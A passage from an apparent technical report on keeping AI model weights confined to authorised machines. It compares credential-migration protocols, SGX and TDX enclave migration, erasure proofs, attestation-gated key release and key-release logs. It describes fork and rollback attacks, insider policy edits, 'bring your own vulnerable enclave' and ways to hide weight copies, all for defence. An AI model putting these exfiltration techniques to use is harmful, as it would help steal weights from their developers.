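*Migration of credentials and/or domains between trusted hardware subscription modules* (Guccione, Cha and colleagues, 2015), an InterDigital patent, is the work most similar to the 2007 protocol. Andreas Schmidt, the first author of the 2007 design, is one of the inventors. The user still requests the migration, but the remote owner now has to approve it. Both devices send the remote owner their policies, their configurations and a list of any components that failed an integrity check. If the target's configuration is unsuitable, the remote owner can negotiate a different one before giving permission.

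After the transfer, the source reports to the remote owner whether it destroyed its copy of the credentials. It may not have, because another party's policy on the source device can forbid the deletion. In that case, Guccione and colleagues let the remote owner, who at least knows about the second copy, decide whether the same credentials can exist on two devices.

| Design | Who authorises the move | Is the target attested? | Third party needed? | Is deletion confirmed? |
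|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 protocol | Device owners, under the operator's stored policy | Yes, to the source | No | No, the source reports to nobody |
| TPM 2.0 duplication | Anyone who satisfies the policy set by the key's creator | Not by the command itself | No, though a recovery service is possible | No deletion step |
| Shepherd and colleagues | Service manager | Yes, to the manager and the source | Yes, the service manager | Yes, to the manager |
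| Arfaoui and colleagues | User and service provider | Suggested, not part of the model | Yes, the administrator and the service provider | Only if the provider's policy requires deletion |
| Kostiainen and colleagues | User, by password; also the issuer if copying is forbidden | Device certificate only | Yes, the backup server | No deletion step |
| Guccione and colleagues | User, then remote owner | Yes, to the remote owner | Yes, the remote owner | The source reports yes or no |

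For model weights, the protocol of Shepherd and colleagues is the best starting point of the six. It has the strongest checks on both machines. It needs a manager that is always online, which is a drawback for phones but almost no burden for a data centre. It has no rule inside the hardware that limits where a key may go, but a TPM 2.0 policy could supply one for the wrapping key.

### Enrolling each device afresh

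Migration is unnecessary if every device gets its own credential. The old device's key then stays on that device, and the issuer stops accepting it when the user retires the device. However, the user has to register each new device with every issuer, which can be tedious for somebody with dozens of accounts.

*Protecting (Anonymous) Credentials with the Trusted Computing Group's Trusted Platform Modules V1.2* (Camenisch, 2005) describes a basic scheme that ties each credential to the TPM that received it, to stop malware from stealing credentials and users from lending them to friends. An extended version lets a user use credentials on several devices by splitting each credential in two. The user registers each device once and receives a device credential, whose secret stays in that device's TPM. Application credentials, such as a subscription to a service, work on all the user's registered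 devices. A service accepts an application credential only together with a device credential for the same user, so a friend who copies only the application credential cannot use it. The issuer of device credentials can also limit how many devices each user registers.

Passkeys, the cryptographic keys that are replacing passwords on many websites, can be synchronised or device-bound. Apple's and Google's password managers synchronise passkeys in encrypted form between a user's devices, so a new phone receives the old keys. A passkey on a hardware security key normally stays there, so a user who buys a second security key has to register it with each website. Synchronised passkeys suit most consumers, for whom losing access is the more likely problem, while device-bound ones suit organisations that need to know which hardware holds a key. Websites can distinguish the two by a flag in the login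 response that shows whether the passkey can be backed up.

A developer can easily apply device-bound enrolment to the keys that protect its weights, because key release already encrypts the weights' key for one attested machine at a time, and no machine has to pass a secret to another. But the developer's second machine decrypts the same weights as the first, whereas a bank issues a new secret when it enrols a new phone.

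## Deleting the source and preventing a second live copy

When a developer enrols a new machine to serve its model, the old machine keeps its key and weights until something removes them. Whether the new machine holds the only live copy therefore depends on what happens on the old machine, and on what the developer can learn about it over a network that may fail or be under an attacker's control.

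### Deleting too early or too late

Suppose module A holds the only copy of a key, K, and has to move it to module B. A could delete first:

1. A encrypts K so that only B can open it.
2. A deletes its own copy of K.
3. A sends the encrypted file, but B breaks down before it can store K.

Nobody has K any more. A could keep the encrypted file and send it again, which is safe because only B can open it. Resending helps if the connection drops, but not if B is broken.

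Alternatively, A could wait for B to confirm:

1. A encrypts K for B, sends the file and keeps K.
2. B stores K and starts to use it.
3. B sends a confirmation, which never arrives.

Both modules now have a working K. A receives no confirmation, which is also what would happen if B had never received K, so A can't determine whether deleting K is safe. An attacker who controls the network can keep both copies alive indefinitely by blocking the confirmation. More confirmations don't help, because the sender of the last message can't determine whether it arrived. This is the two generals problem, which has no solution on a link that can lose any message.

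A can avoid the worst of both cases by locking K instead of deleting it. A stops using K when it sends the file, and unlocks K only if it confirms that B will never use its copy. A fault can then leave no live copy for a while, but it can't leave two. This works only if the lock survives a restart and nobody can bypass it by restoring an old copy of A's disk.

A third party makes recovery easier. In the 2018 protocol for hardware enclaves, a service manager instructs the source to delete its copy of the key after the target confirms that it has stored one. If the manager also keeps a permanent record of each decision, both machines can check after a crash which of them should have the key. The manager still can't force an unresponsive source to delete anything. If the third party has its own copy of K, a delete-first transfer that fails only has to be repeated.

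A trusted counter, which can go up but never down, helps enforce the lock. The source writes the counter's value into every file it saves and later accepts only a file whose value matches the counter. Raising or destroying the counter makes all earlier files useless, including any that the machine's operator has hidden. The counter doesn't help the source find out whether the target received K.

### Forking and rollback

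In a fork, two instances continue from the same saved state. In a rollback, somebody restores an old state and the instance loses its record of what has happened since. *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud* (Gu, Hua and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of each. SGX is Intel's technology for creating a hardware enclave inside a single application.

In the fork attack, a user of a mail server in an enclave drafts an email to several friends, removes one of them, Eve, from the list, and then sends it. A malicious cloud operator copies the enclave between the draft and the removal. The original processes and confirms the removal, but the copy, which still has Eve on the list, sends the email. In the rollback attack, a server raises an alarm after three wrong passwords. The operator saves the enclave's state, makes three guesses, restores the saved state and guesses again.

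Without migration, SGX prevents both attacks on a running enclave, because the operator can't copy its memory. Files on disk need counters as well. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, showed that a migration system that forgets about the counters brings the attacks back. One of their targets is Teechan, a system in which two enclaves exchange cryptocurrency payments:

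1. The operator tells the enclave on the source machine to shut down. The enclave sets its counter to 1 and saves its state as version 1. The operator then restarts it from this file.
2. The operator migrates the enclave. On the destination machine it makes payments and saves later versions, using a new counter there.
3. The operator restarts the program on the source machine with the version 1 file. The counter on that machine is still 1, so the enclave accepts the file.

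Two copies of the enclave now run with different records of who has paid whom. For a rollback, the operator lets the enclave save several more versions on the source machine before migrating it. The counter on the destination machine starts from zero, so when it reaches 1, the old version 1 file is valid again. The rollback requires files that both machines can decrypt, for example because a cloud key service supplies the encryption key.

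Model weights don't change while a model answers questions, so the harm from forking a model server is the extra copy, not corrupted data. Rollback still matters because permissions can change. Suppose an enclave seals the key to the weights on a provider's disk so that it can restart quickly. The provider copies the sealed file in January, and in March the developer ends the contract and the enclave deletes its file. If no counter protects the file, the provider can restore the January copy and restart the enclave. The developer can prevent this by forbidding the program to seal the key, so that every restart needs a new key release.

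### Enclave migration designs

Gu and colleagues add a control thread to each enclave. When a migration begins, it waits until all the other threads have stopped changing the enclave's memory, then encrypts that memory under a fresh migration key. The untrusted operating system moves the encrypted data to the new machine. The control thread attests the new enclave and sends it the migration key last, over the only secure channel it will open. After that, the control thread never resumes the source enclave, which they call "self-destroy". If somebody cancels the migration earlier, the thread deletes the migration key, which makes the encrypted data useless.

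This is a delete-first design, but the large, failure-prone part of the transfer finishes before the source gives up its state, so only the loss of one short message can destroy the enclave. For a virtual machine containing 64 enclaves, migration took only 4.7% longer and the interruption grew by only 3 milliseconds.

The self-destruction may not be permanent. The control thread leaves a flag set in memory, which keeps the other threads waiting in a loop indefinitely. Alder and colleagues point out that Gu and colleagues don't say whether the flag is also saved to disk. If it isn't, restarting the program clears the flag and the fork attack on Teechan works. If it is, the enclave can never return to that machine, because a legitimate return looks just like a fork.

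Alder and colleagues solve this with the hardware counters. Each machine has a "migration enclave", and a library inside each application enclave handles sealing and counters:

1. The library stops the enclave's work and destroys its counters on the source machine. It waits until the hardware reports success.
2. It gives the counter values and the key to the sealed files to the local migration enclave.
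3. The two migration enclaves attest to each other, check that both machines belong to the same cloud provider, and transfer the data.
4. The migration enclave on the destination passes the data only to an enclave with exactly the same code as the original.
5. The destination confirms, and the source's migration enclave deletes the data.

An old file on the source machine refers to a counter that no longer exists, and SGX never gives a new counter the same identity. The enclave can still return to that machine later, with new counters. The migration enclave keeps the data until the confirmation arrives, so the data survives a crash at the destination. Migration added an average of 0.47 seconds over 1,000 trials. Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer, and sealing became slightly faster.

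The confirmation is still a weak point in the design. If a transfer fails, the source's migration enclave can send the data to a different destination, but Alder and colleagues don't explain how the enclave distinguishes a failed transfer from a blocked confirmation. If the first destination did receive the data, sending it to another creates a fork.

Another problem for model developers is that the cloud provider sets the rules, because it gives the migration enclaves the certificates that determine which machines count as its own. Alder and colleagues require the machine owner to authorise every migration, but a developer that distrusts the provider would want to authorise migrations itself.

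Counters also have practical drawbacks. Alder and colleagues cite complaints that SGX counters are slow and wear out. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) avoids counters by having a service's clients collectively keep enough information about its history to expose a fork or rollback, even after the enclave has moved. Throughput was 72% to 98% of that of a comparable service without this protection. The method suits a shared database, whose users notice when their histories diverge. It offers little for weights, because a thief who runs a second copy privately doesn't need the developer's clients.

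More recent work focuses on larger enclaves and on state that changes during the move. Older SGX designs stop the enclave, copy everything and restart it, so the interruption grows with memory. *ConstMig* (2023) cut total downtime by 77% to 96% for enclaves with several gigabytes of memory. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) presents a way to move an enclave's saved and running state together, with each machine verifying the other's enclave. Much of this is unnecessary for a model server because the weights don't change. The developer can send the encrypted weights to the new site days ahead and move only the key at the end.

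### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud providers increasingly protect whole virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own operating system, instead of single applications. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and a provider can move a TDX virtual machine while it runs. Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2026), a draft for community review, describes how the hardware and its trusted software prevent duplicates. Its central rule, already present in the September 2025 edition (Intel, 2025), is that either the source or the destination may run after a migration, but not both.

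A small helper virtual machine on each side, the "migration TD", attests to its counterpart and exchanges session keys. The provider's ordinary software, which Intel doesn't trust, then carries the encrypted memory across. Two signed-off states, represented by cryptographically protected tokens, decide who may run:

| Stage | Can the source run? | Can the destination run? | If the migration fails |
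|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | Yes | No | The source carries on |
| Source paused | No | No | The provider cancels and the source resumes |
| Source has issued a start token | No | No | The source resumes only if the destination issues an abort token |
| Destination has committed | No | Yes | The source stays stopped |

In Intel's protocol, the source agrees not to run when it sends the start token. The destination agrees not to run when it issues an abort token, which it can't do after it has committed. The source therefore never restarts just because it hasn't heard from the destination, which closes the gap in the design of Alder and colleagues. Preventing duplication this way can mean losing the virtual machine, because the source can't resume if the destination breaks down after receiving the start token and before issuing an abort token.

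Intel also guards against rollback. Every migration needs new session keys, so data recorded during an earlier one can't be replayed. Within a migration, Intel divides the transfer into numbered rounds and rejects memory pages from an earlier round. Intel excludes snapshots, which would let a provider store a virtual machine indefinitely and start it later on any suitable machine, and says they would need additional security measures.

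Accelerators don't migrate with the virtual machine. The TDX Connect extension lets a TDX machine work directly with attached devices, but the provider has to detach them before pausing the source. Intel's list of what migrates includes the virtual machine's memory and processor state, but no device memory. The weights on the accelerators would therefore stay behind, and the software at the destination would have to load them again. Reloading takes time, but a developer may prefer it to adding a mechanism that can export plaintext weights from an accelerator.

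More seriously, the provider can move the virtual machine without telling the developer. Intel doesn't require a new attestation after a migration, and it leaves the migration policy to whoever writes the migration TD. It acknowledges that a migratable virtual machine's security depends on the whole pool of machines to which it could move. A developer that releases a key to one such virtual machine has in effect approved the entire pool. The attestation does show whether a virtual machine is migratable, and it includes a measurement of the migration TD. The developer can therefore refuse to release keys to migratable virtual machines and start a new, non-migratable one at each site.

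### Evidence of deletion

A source that runs attested code can sign a report that it has deleted its copy. The attestation gives the remote owner reason to believe the program sends this report only after deleting. But an enclave stores its files on a disk the host controls, and it can't tell whether the host has copied them. The report is more reliable if it concerns something the host can't copy, such as a key in the enclave's own memory or a hardware counter. Alder and colleagues' library destroys the counters for this reason, instead of trying to delete every old file.

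Shepherd and colleagues, whose 2018 protocol ends with such a report, note in their discussion of revocation that a malicious device may ignore a deletion order and keep using the credential. They therefore want other parties to report any use of it to a maintenance authority, but nobody could report the private use of stolen weights.

Destroying the wrapping key is usually better than trying to erase the weights. If a provider has made ten backups of the encrypted file, erasing one 32-byte key makes all ten unreadable. This works only if no other copy of the key exists, and a backup of the key is easier to hide than a backup of the weights. Shepherd and colleagues describe a scheme by Katzenbeisser and colleagues for rejecting revoked keys that are restored from a backup. The TPM issues a keyed hash for each permitted key, using the current value of an internal counter. To revoke a key,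 the owner raises the counter and renews the hashes of all the other keys. The revoked key may still be on the disk, but the TPM no longer accepts it.

Destroying the key doesn't affect weights that the machine has already decrypted. A proof of secure erasure can cover these, and it doesn't require trust in the machine's software or in its attestation key:

1. The developer lists all the memory in the source machine.
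2. It sends the machine the same amount of fresh random data. To store this, the machine has to overwrite everything else.
3. It asks for blocks of the data at random positions and allows very little time for each answer.

Random data can't be compressed. If the machine secretly keeps 360 gigabytes of weights, it has to discard about 360 gigabytes of the random data. When a fraction *f* of the data is missing, the chance that *q* independent requests all miss the gap is:

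(1 − *f*)^*q*

On a machine with 3.6 terabytes of memory, the hidden weights take up a tenth of the space, so *f* is 0.1. After 100 requests, the chance that they remain undetected is about 1 in 38,000.

This is one of the few places where the size of the weights helps the defender. But a machine that kept only a 32-byte key would lack just 32 of 3.6 trillion bytes, and random requests would almost certainly miss them. The developer could expose even a gap that small by demanding a hash of all the data together with a new nonce. Even then, the key might be in a processor register or a network card's buffer, which the developer's list could easily omit.

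The developer must send all the random data, because a machine given only a small seed for calculating it could keep the seed, leave the weights where they are and recalculate blocks on request. If the machine has 30 terabytes of disks as well as its memory, filling both takes seven and a half hours at 10 gigabits per second. The machine must have no other connection during the test, or it could store the random data elsewhere and fetch blocks when it needs them.

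A worse problem is that the test cannot detect a copy made before it runs. An operator could compress the weights, save them to a separate drive and unplug it, and the machine would pass because its own memory is empty. If compression shrank the example model to a tenth of its size, the copy would be 360 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A developer can therefore use the proof when a machine leaves a guarded building or goes back to a leasing company, but needs other controls to ensure that nobody copied the weights while the machine was in service.

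### From one copy to a counted set

A phone credential may exist only on the phone, so a user who loses it in transit may have to visit a shop to replace it. A developer, however, has a master copy of its weights. If a transfer to a cloud provider fails, the developer can send the file again, or only the key if the encrypted file has already arrived. It can therefore delete the source enclave's copy first, and has no reason to accept even a short period with an unauthorised second copy.

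A popular model also needs many copies at once, so the developer wants a guarantee that the number of live copies never exceeds the number it has authorised. Suppose it has authorised 40 replicas of the example model. To move one, it stops the old replica, waits for evidence of deletion and then releases the key at the new site. Capacity falls by 2.5% in the meantime. If that is too much, the developer can authorise a 41st replica for the duration of the move.

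The developer's key server can limit how many times it releases the key, because no new machine can decrypt the weights without the server. Limiting the number of live copies is harder. A replica that stops responding may have crashed, or it may still be running after the provider cut its connection. If the server authorises a replacement immediately, there may be more live copies than the limit allows.

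Leases can solve this. The server gives each replica permission to run for a fixed period, such as an hour, and the approved program erases the key and the weights if it can't renew the permission. After an hour without contact, the server can safely authorise a replacement. This requires the enclave to have a clock that the host can't slow down or stop. Granting permission for a fixed number of requests removes the need for a clock, but then a provider could freeze the replica halfway through and resume it a month later. The developer would know the maximum amount of work a missing replica could still do, but not when it might do it.

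Gu and colleagues use a similar check when a provider wants to save an enclave and resume it later. The enclave has to get the encryption key from its owner each time, so the owner has a log of the requests and can refuse suspicious ones. They rejected this check for live migration because asking every owner to attest every move would be impractical, but it would be routine for a developer with a few dozen sites.

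| Protocol part | Effect on the number of copies | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Key release by the developer | Enforces a limit on new copies | Approved code that neither saves the key nor passes it on |
| Leases | Enforce a limit on live copies, after a delay | Approved code and a trusted clock |
| Destroying counters (Alder and colleagues) | Stops the source from reviving old files | Counter hardware |
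| Start and abort tokens (Intel) | Keep the number constant during a move | Genuine TDX hardware and software on both sides |
| TPM 2.0 duplication policy | Limits where a key can go, but leaves the original in place | The TPM and a correct policy |
| Deletion report (Shepherd and colleagues) | Records a deletion | Approved code at the source |
| Proof of secure erasure | Records that one machine is empty at one time | A complete list of its memory |

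The counts in the table include only copies that approved software holds, so if somebody reads the plaintext weights out of an accelerator's memory, the count stays at 40.

The record itself needs protection from rollback. Suppose the key server crashes and an administrator restores yesterday's backup, from before the last five releases. The backup lists 35 authorised replicas instead of 40, so the server will approve five more, for a total of 45. An attacker with access to the backups could do this deliberately. A single hardware counter in the server would expose the old record, but if the counter broke, all releases could stop. *ReplicaTEE* (2018), a study of replicating enclaves in the cloud, describes an alternative called ROTE, in which enclaves on several machines maintain the counter together. An administrator has to choose the group in advance and can't change it while the service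 runs. This would be inconvenient for a cloud with thousands of customers, but a developer could easily place a few machines in its own buildings.

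## Sending encrypted weights and releasing the key after attestation

In the 2007 protocol, the source phone encrypts its whole subsystem under a new symmetric key and binds only that key to the target's configuration. This works for a file of any size, so a model developer can encrypt its weights in advance, send the encrypted file by any convenient route, and apply the attestation checks only to the key.

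### Encrypting the weights once

In envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the weights and a key-encryption key wraps the data key. The key-encryption key stays in a key service, a server that stores keys and controls which machines may use them. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the enclave sends the wrapped data key with its attestation, and the service unwraps the data key and returns it.

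The key at the top of the hierarchy therefore never moves, whereas the 2007 protocol had to send the SRK to the new phone. However, every machine that runs the model receives the data key.

At a full 100 gigabits per second, the example model takes just under five minutes to transfer:

2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 288 seconds

The 32-byte key would occupy the same link for less than 3 nanoseconds, so the delay in releasing it comes almost entirely from the attestation exchange. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* lists three routes for the ciphertext: encrypted files in the software image, encrypted storage that the machine mounts, or a download after the machine starts. Sending the ciphertext by courier on physical drives would also work.

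The provider can back up the encrypted weights and cache them in several regions without tracking the copies, because no copy is readable without the data key. But anyone who obtains that key can decrypt every copy, including those the provider has forgotten, so the security of the weights now depends on keeping the key secure.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's usage limits. AES-GCM, a common choice, can encrypt at most about 68.7 gigabytes in one operation, so the example model needs at least 53 pieces. Each piece needs its own nonce, because reusing one would reveal information about both pieces. If the software picks nonces at random, the standard allows about 4.3 billion operations per key. Encrypting the model in 4-kilobyte disk blocks takes about 880 million operations, so encrypting it a fifth time under the same key would exceed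 the limit. Larger pieces avoid the problem. The developer should also include the model version and each piece's position in that piece's integrity check, or a provider could substitute pieces of an older version unnoticed.

If all sites share one data key, they can use the same encrypted file, but the developer can't end one site's access by destroying the key, because the other sites still need it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. If each site has its own data key, the developer can destroy one without affecting the others. The developer must then encrypt the weights separately for each site, which takes only 15 minutes for 3.6 terabytes at 4 gigabytes per second.

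### NVIDIA's reference flow

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, for running proprietary models on virtual machines that the customer hosts. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has nine steps:

1. The developer builds and signs a guest image, which contains all the software for the virtual machine. It encrypts the model, writes a key-release policy, and loads the keys and the policy into a key service on the customer's premises.
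2. The customer's platform operator sets up the firmware and the host system, and switches the accelerators to confidential mode.
3. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine from the developer's image.
4. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the accelerator, along with measurements of the guest image, all tied to the nonce.
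5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and the policy.
6. The key broker, a part of the key service, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result.
7. The broker sends the model key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory.
9. The inference service starts to accept requests.

The operator carries out steps 2 and 3 on equipment that the developer can't inspect, so the verifier has to detect anything done wrong there. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or guest software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and accelerators in an unapproved state. Processor evidence alone would not be enough, because an approved virtual machine could be connected to an accelerator in ordinary mode, and the weights would then be in memory without the accelerator's confidential protections.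 The shared nonce shows that both reports are fresh, but not that they describe parts of the same machine. For that, the verifier relies on the approved guest software, which collects the accelerator's report itself.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to "fail closed", so any mismatch with the reference values blocks the key. If the customer installs a firmware update and restarts the machine, the model may stay offline until somebody adds the new firmware to those values. A developer should accept such outages, because the alternative is to release the key to a machine whose state nobody has checked.

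A model as large as the example needs several key releases. It requires at least 45 accelerators, so with eight accelerators per machine, one replica needs six machines, and each machine needs a key. Since each machine loads only its own share of the weights, the developer could encrypt the six shares under six different data keys. A compromised machine would then have the key to 600 gigabytes instead of all 3.6 terabytes.

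The developer builds the guest image, so the customer may worry that the image leaks the customer's data. For sensitive deployments, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests source reviews or evidence from reproducible builds, in which both parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs.

In the container version described in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, an online verification service run by NVIDIA or Intel can check the evidence. The developer then relies on the chip manufacturer both to make the chip and to judge the evidence. The AI application finally receives the key in plaintext, so the developer has to make sure the application never writes it anywhere.

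### A key service in the customer's building

According to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026), moving a model onto equipment that the customer owns "changes who must verify the stack before sensitive assets are released". In NVIDIA's flow, the verification service and the keys may also be on the customer's premises. The customer already has the encrypted weights, so it can decrypt them if it manages to extract the data key from the service or change the release policy.

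NVIDIA's main protection against this is to separate roles. A "key-release authority" controls the reference values, the policy and the configuration of the key service, and by default it does not administer the host or the virtual machines. An employee who runs the servers therefore can't approve a modified image. But if the customer is also the key-release authority, two of its employees can approve one by working together. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the key-release services to the authority and the platform provider, and the developer has to specify in the contract who fills those two roles.

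Hardware gives the keys some further protection. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses products from the security company Fortanix for both attestation and key storage. Fortanix (2025) described key release controlled by a hardware security module when it announced a joint on-premises platform with NVIDIA. It says that its key manager runs in Intel SGX enclaves and that even malicious insiders, or Fortanix itself, cannot reach the keys. It also sells the key manager as an appliance certified to level 3 of 4 under a US government standard for cryptographic hardware.

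These are a vendor's claims, and they mostly concern reading keys out of the device. An administrator who is allowed to edit the policy can bypass those protections by adding the hash of a modified image to the approved list. The service then releases the key to that image, as designed. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attacks among the threats its architecture does not cover. A customer that hosts the key service in its own building is well placed to attempt all three.

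Pattern Labs and Anthropic are stricter. They hold that the model's owner loses all assurance that the weights are confidential if anyone else controls the key service and only software policies protect it. By this standard, the claim in NVIDIA's *Introduction* that the developer "retains exclusive control" of the weights is true only if the developer alone can change the policy, tamper-resistant hardware enforces this even against people with physical access to the machines, and the service is protected from rollback.

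Pattern Labs, which has since changed its name to Irregular, and Anthropic compare three other places for the key service:

- The developer's own account with the cloud provider that hosts the model is the most convenient, because the provider's key service may already support its enclaves. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, gain decryption rights with a simple policy edit, and decrypt them.

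- On a machine that the developer owns, an attacker in the cloud account can't edit the policy. The developer has to build and secure the key service itself, though, and mistakes in checking attestations are easy to make.

- Inside the enclave that runs the model, the service can generate a key that never leaves the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand this option. It is hard to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage. The key may then exist only in the memory of an enclave that has to run without interruption.

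NVIDIA accepts any implementation that preserves its trust boundaries, so a developer could follow the architecture and still keep the key service on its own machine. Each replica would then need a network connection when it starts, which most data centres have. If the customer's network is disconnected, the developer can't keep the key service on its own machine and depends on the hardware of the key service at the customer's site.

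Whoever runs the service also has to keep the approved list short and remove retired software from it, especially software retired because of a security flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "bring your own vulnerable enclave", in which an attacker starts an old version of the enclave with a known flaw, lets it pass attestation and takes it over once it has the key.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

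OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that WCM is a developer preview with a Python toolkit and a public test suite. OPAQUE wrote it for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, where the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

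Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and contains their release policy, which lists the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence a machine must provide. The developer and a "custodian", who operates the key broker, both sign the policy. Key release then works much as in NVIDIA's flow. The broker checks the evidence against a manifest chosen in advance. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, a customer could write a permissive one and sign it with its own keys.

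The two signatures prevent the custodian from presenting a changed policy as the developer's, but a custodian could still modify its own broker to skip the check. WCM therefore still requires either a custodian that the developer trusts or hardware that confines the broker.

WCM's main addition is that the machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. A developer needs this kind of lease to limit the number of live copies. Siddique warns that deployers have to connect WCM to the serving software and to a suitable clock, and that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The machine also needs to wipe the decrypted weights.

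For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. Handling renewals on the same service could make this impractical. If forty replicas ran on six machines each and all 240 machines renewed hourly, the service would get a request every 15 seconds. The developer can avoid this by using one server that stays online to sign renewals and another that holds the keys and comes online only to release them.

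The evidence that WCM works is still thin. For the article, Siddique ran a public example in which the broker released a key to approved software and refused it to a version with a different measurement. The example used made-up attestation evidence, a placeholder key and no enclave. All 91 cases in the test suite passed, but they too use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on accelerators. Siddique calls this a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. A developer would have to repeat that test on the machines it plans to use.

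Two of the limits would remain even in a perfect implementation. Siddique points out that an approved application with an export function still has that function after it passes attestation. A valid signature also doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware, which Pogorelec notes is a documented risk.

### The 2007 protocol and key release compared

| Step in the 2007 protocol | Counterpart for encrypted weights | Does it carry over? |
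|---|---|---|
| 1. The source's owner requests the migration | The operator starts a new machine, which requests the key | Changed: nobody involves the old machine |
| 2. Source and target set up a secure channel | Key service and new machine set up a secure channel | Yes |
| 3. Target verifies the source | New machine authenticates the key service | Partly, but less depends on it |
| 4. Target's owner consents | Operator chooses to start the machine | Yes |
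| 5. Target sends a nonce and its state | Verifier sends the nonce, and the machine returns evidence | Yes, improved |
| 6. Source checks the target's state and policy | Verifier checks the evidence against the release policy | Yes |
| 7. Source locks its state | None | Missing |
| 8. Source encrypts the file and binds a new key to the target | Developer encrypts the weights in advance, and the key service encrypts the data key for each machine | Changed: many machines can receive the same data key |
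| 9. Source sends the file, the bound key, the SRK and the policy | Ciphertext travels by any route, and the key service sends only the data key | Changed: the top-level key stays behind |
| 10. Target decrypts the file and adopts the SRK and policy | Machine decrypts the weights in protected memory | Yes, without the SRK |
| 11. Source deletes its keys | None for the old machine | Missing |
| Outcome: exclusivity, if the policy requires deletion | None: every machine that passes can get the key | Missing |

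The party that checks the evidence now chooses the nonce, which fixes a weakness of the 2007 protocol. Verifying the sender matters less than it did for phones, because a false key from an impostor won't decrypt the weights. The impostor could do harm by also sending a false model that matches the key, but a manifest that identifies the weights would expose the substitution.

The missing steps are all absent because a key service hands out copies of a secret and keeps the original, while the 2007 protocol moves the secret from one device to another. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the company Confidential AI, describes the need behind such services as one for a long-lived secret "that can be shared between different machines", which is close to the opposite of exclusivity. Cloud customers want this because they start and stop machines all day and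 need each new one to open the same data.

The designs do include some deletion steps. NVIDIA's container version clears temporary plaintext files when the virtual machine shuts down. An operator can prevent this by cutting the power, so the files should be encrypted under a key that exists only in the virtual machine's memory. WCM wipes the key when an authorisation lapses. The developer's own plaintext remains on the training machines after the first encryption. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose destroying it immediately or training the model inside an enclave from the beginning.

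To move a replica rather than add one, the developer therefore has to supply the missing steps, for example by letting the old machines' leases run out before releasing the key to the new site. A key service that checks only attestation would release the key immediately.

### What a key-release log proves

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service so that the developer can trace illicit decryption. NVIDIA requires a log of attestations and key releases that excludes prompts, weights and keys. If the service stores the signed evidence and the nonce with each entry, an auditor can recheck the signatures later instead of relying on the service's recorded result.

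A complete log of this kind is good evidence of which chips received the key, what software they reported, and when they received it. It also shows that the service released the key to no other machine. Logged refusals are useful too, because repeated requests from a slightly different image might come from a botched update or from somebody probing the policy, and the developer has reason to find out which.

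The number of key releases doesn't show how many copies are live, though. Forty replicas, each running on six machines, produce 240 log entries when they first start. If the log has 246 entries a month later, one replica may have restarted, or there may be a forty-first. The attestation evidence can help distinguish these cases if it identifies individual chips. Six new entries from the same chips suggest a restart, which would have cleared the old plaintext weights from their memory. If the entries come from other chips, all forty original replicas may still be running.

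Once a machine holds the plaintext weights, it can run the model for a year without adding another log entry, and copying the weights from its memory adds none either. Renewals add regular entries, but these show only that the approved program is still in contact. If an attacker extracts a chip's attestation key and uses it to obtain the data key, the resulting log entry has a valid signature and approved measurements, like all the others.

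The log can also be incomplete, particularly if the customer's administrators run the key service, because they could delete the record of a release. The developer can make deletions detectable by having the service add each entry to a running hash, as a trusted module does with software at start-up. If the developer regularly receives the latest hash, nobody can remove or alter an earlier entry unnoticed. Entries made since the last report can still be changed or deleted. To protect these as well, the service can send each entry to the developer and wait for a signed receipt before it releases the key. The developer then has the record before the machine can decrypt the weights, as long as the customer can't replace the software that waits for the receipt.

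## Approving a transfer and moving weights between secure facilities

A key service can check that a machine runs approved software, but somebody still has to decide whether the machine should have the weights. In the 2007 protocol, the owner of the old phone requests the move, the owner of the new phone consents, and the phone operator's policy sets the limits. The two owners are usually the same customer, who wants the service to keep working. With weights, the owner of the destination may be a cloud provider, a customer, a government or a competitor, and the weights may be worth more to it than the contract.

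### Who fills each role

The developer is the remote owner wherever its weights go. The device owner changes with the destination.

| Destination | Device owner | Who starts the transfer | What the device owner can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own second site | Developer | Developer's staff | Everything, so internal approval is the only check |
| Cloud provider | Provider | Developer, by ordering capacity | Open the machines, reroute traffic, end the contract |
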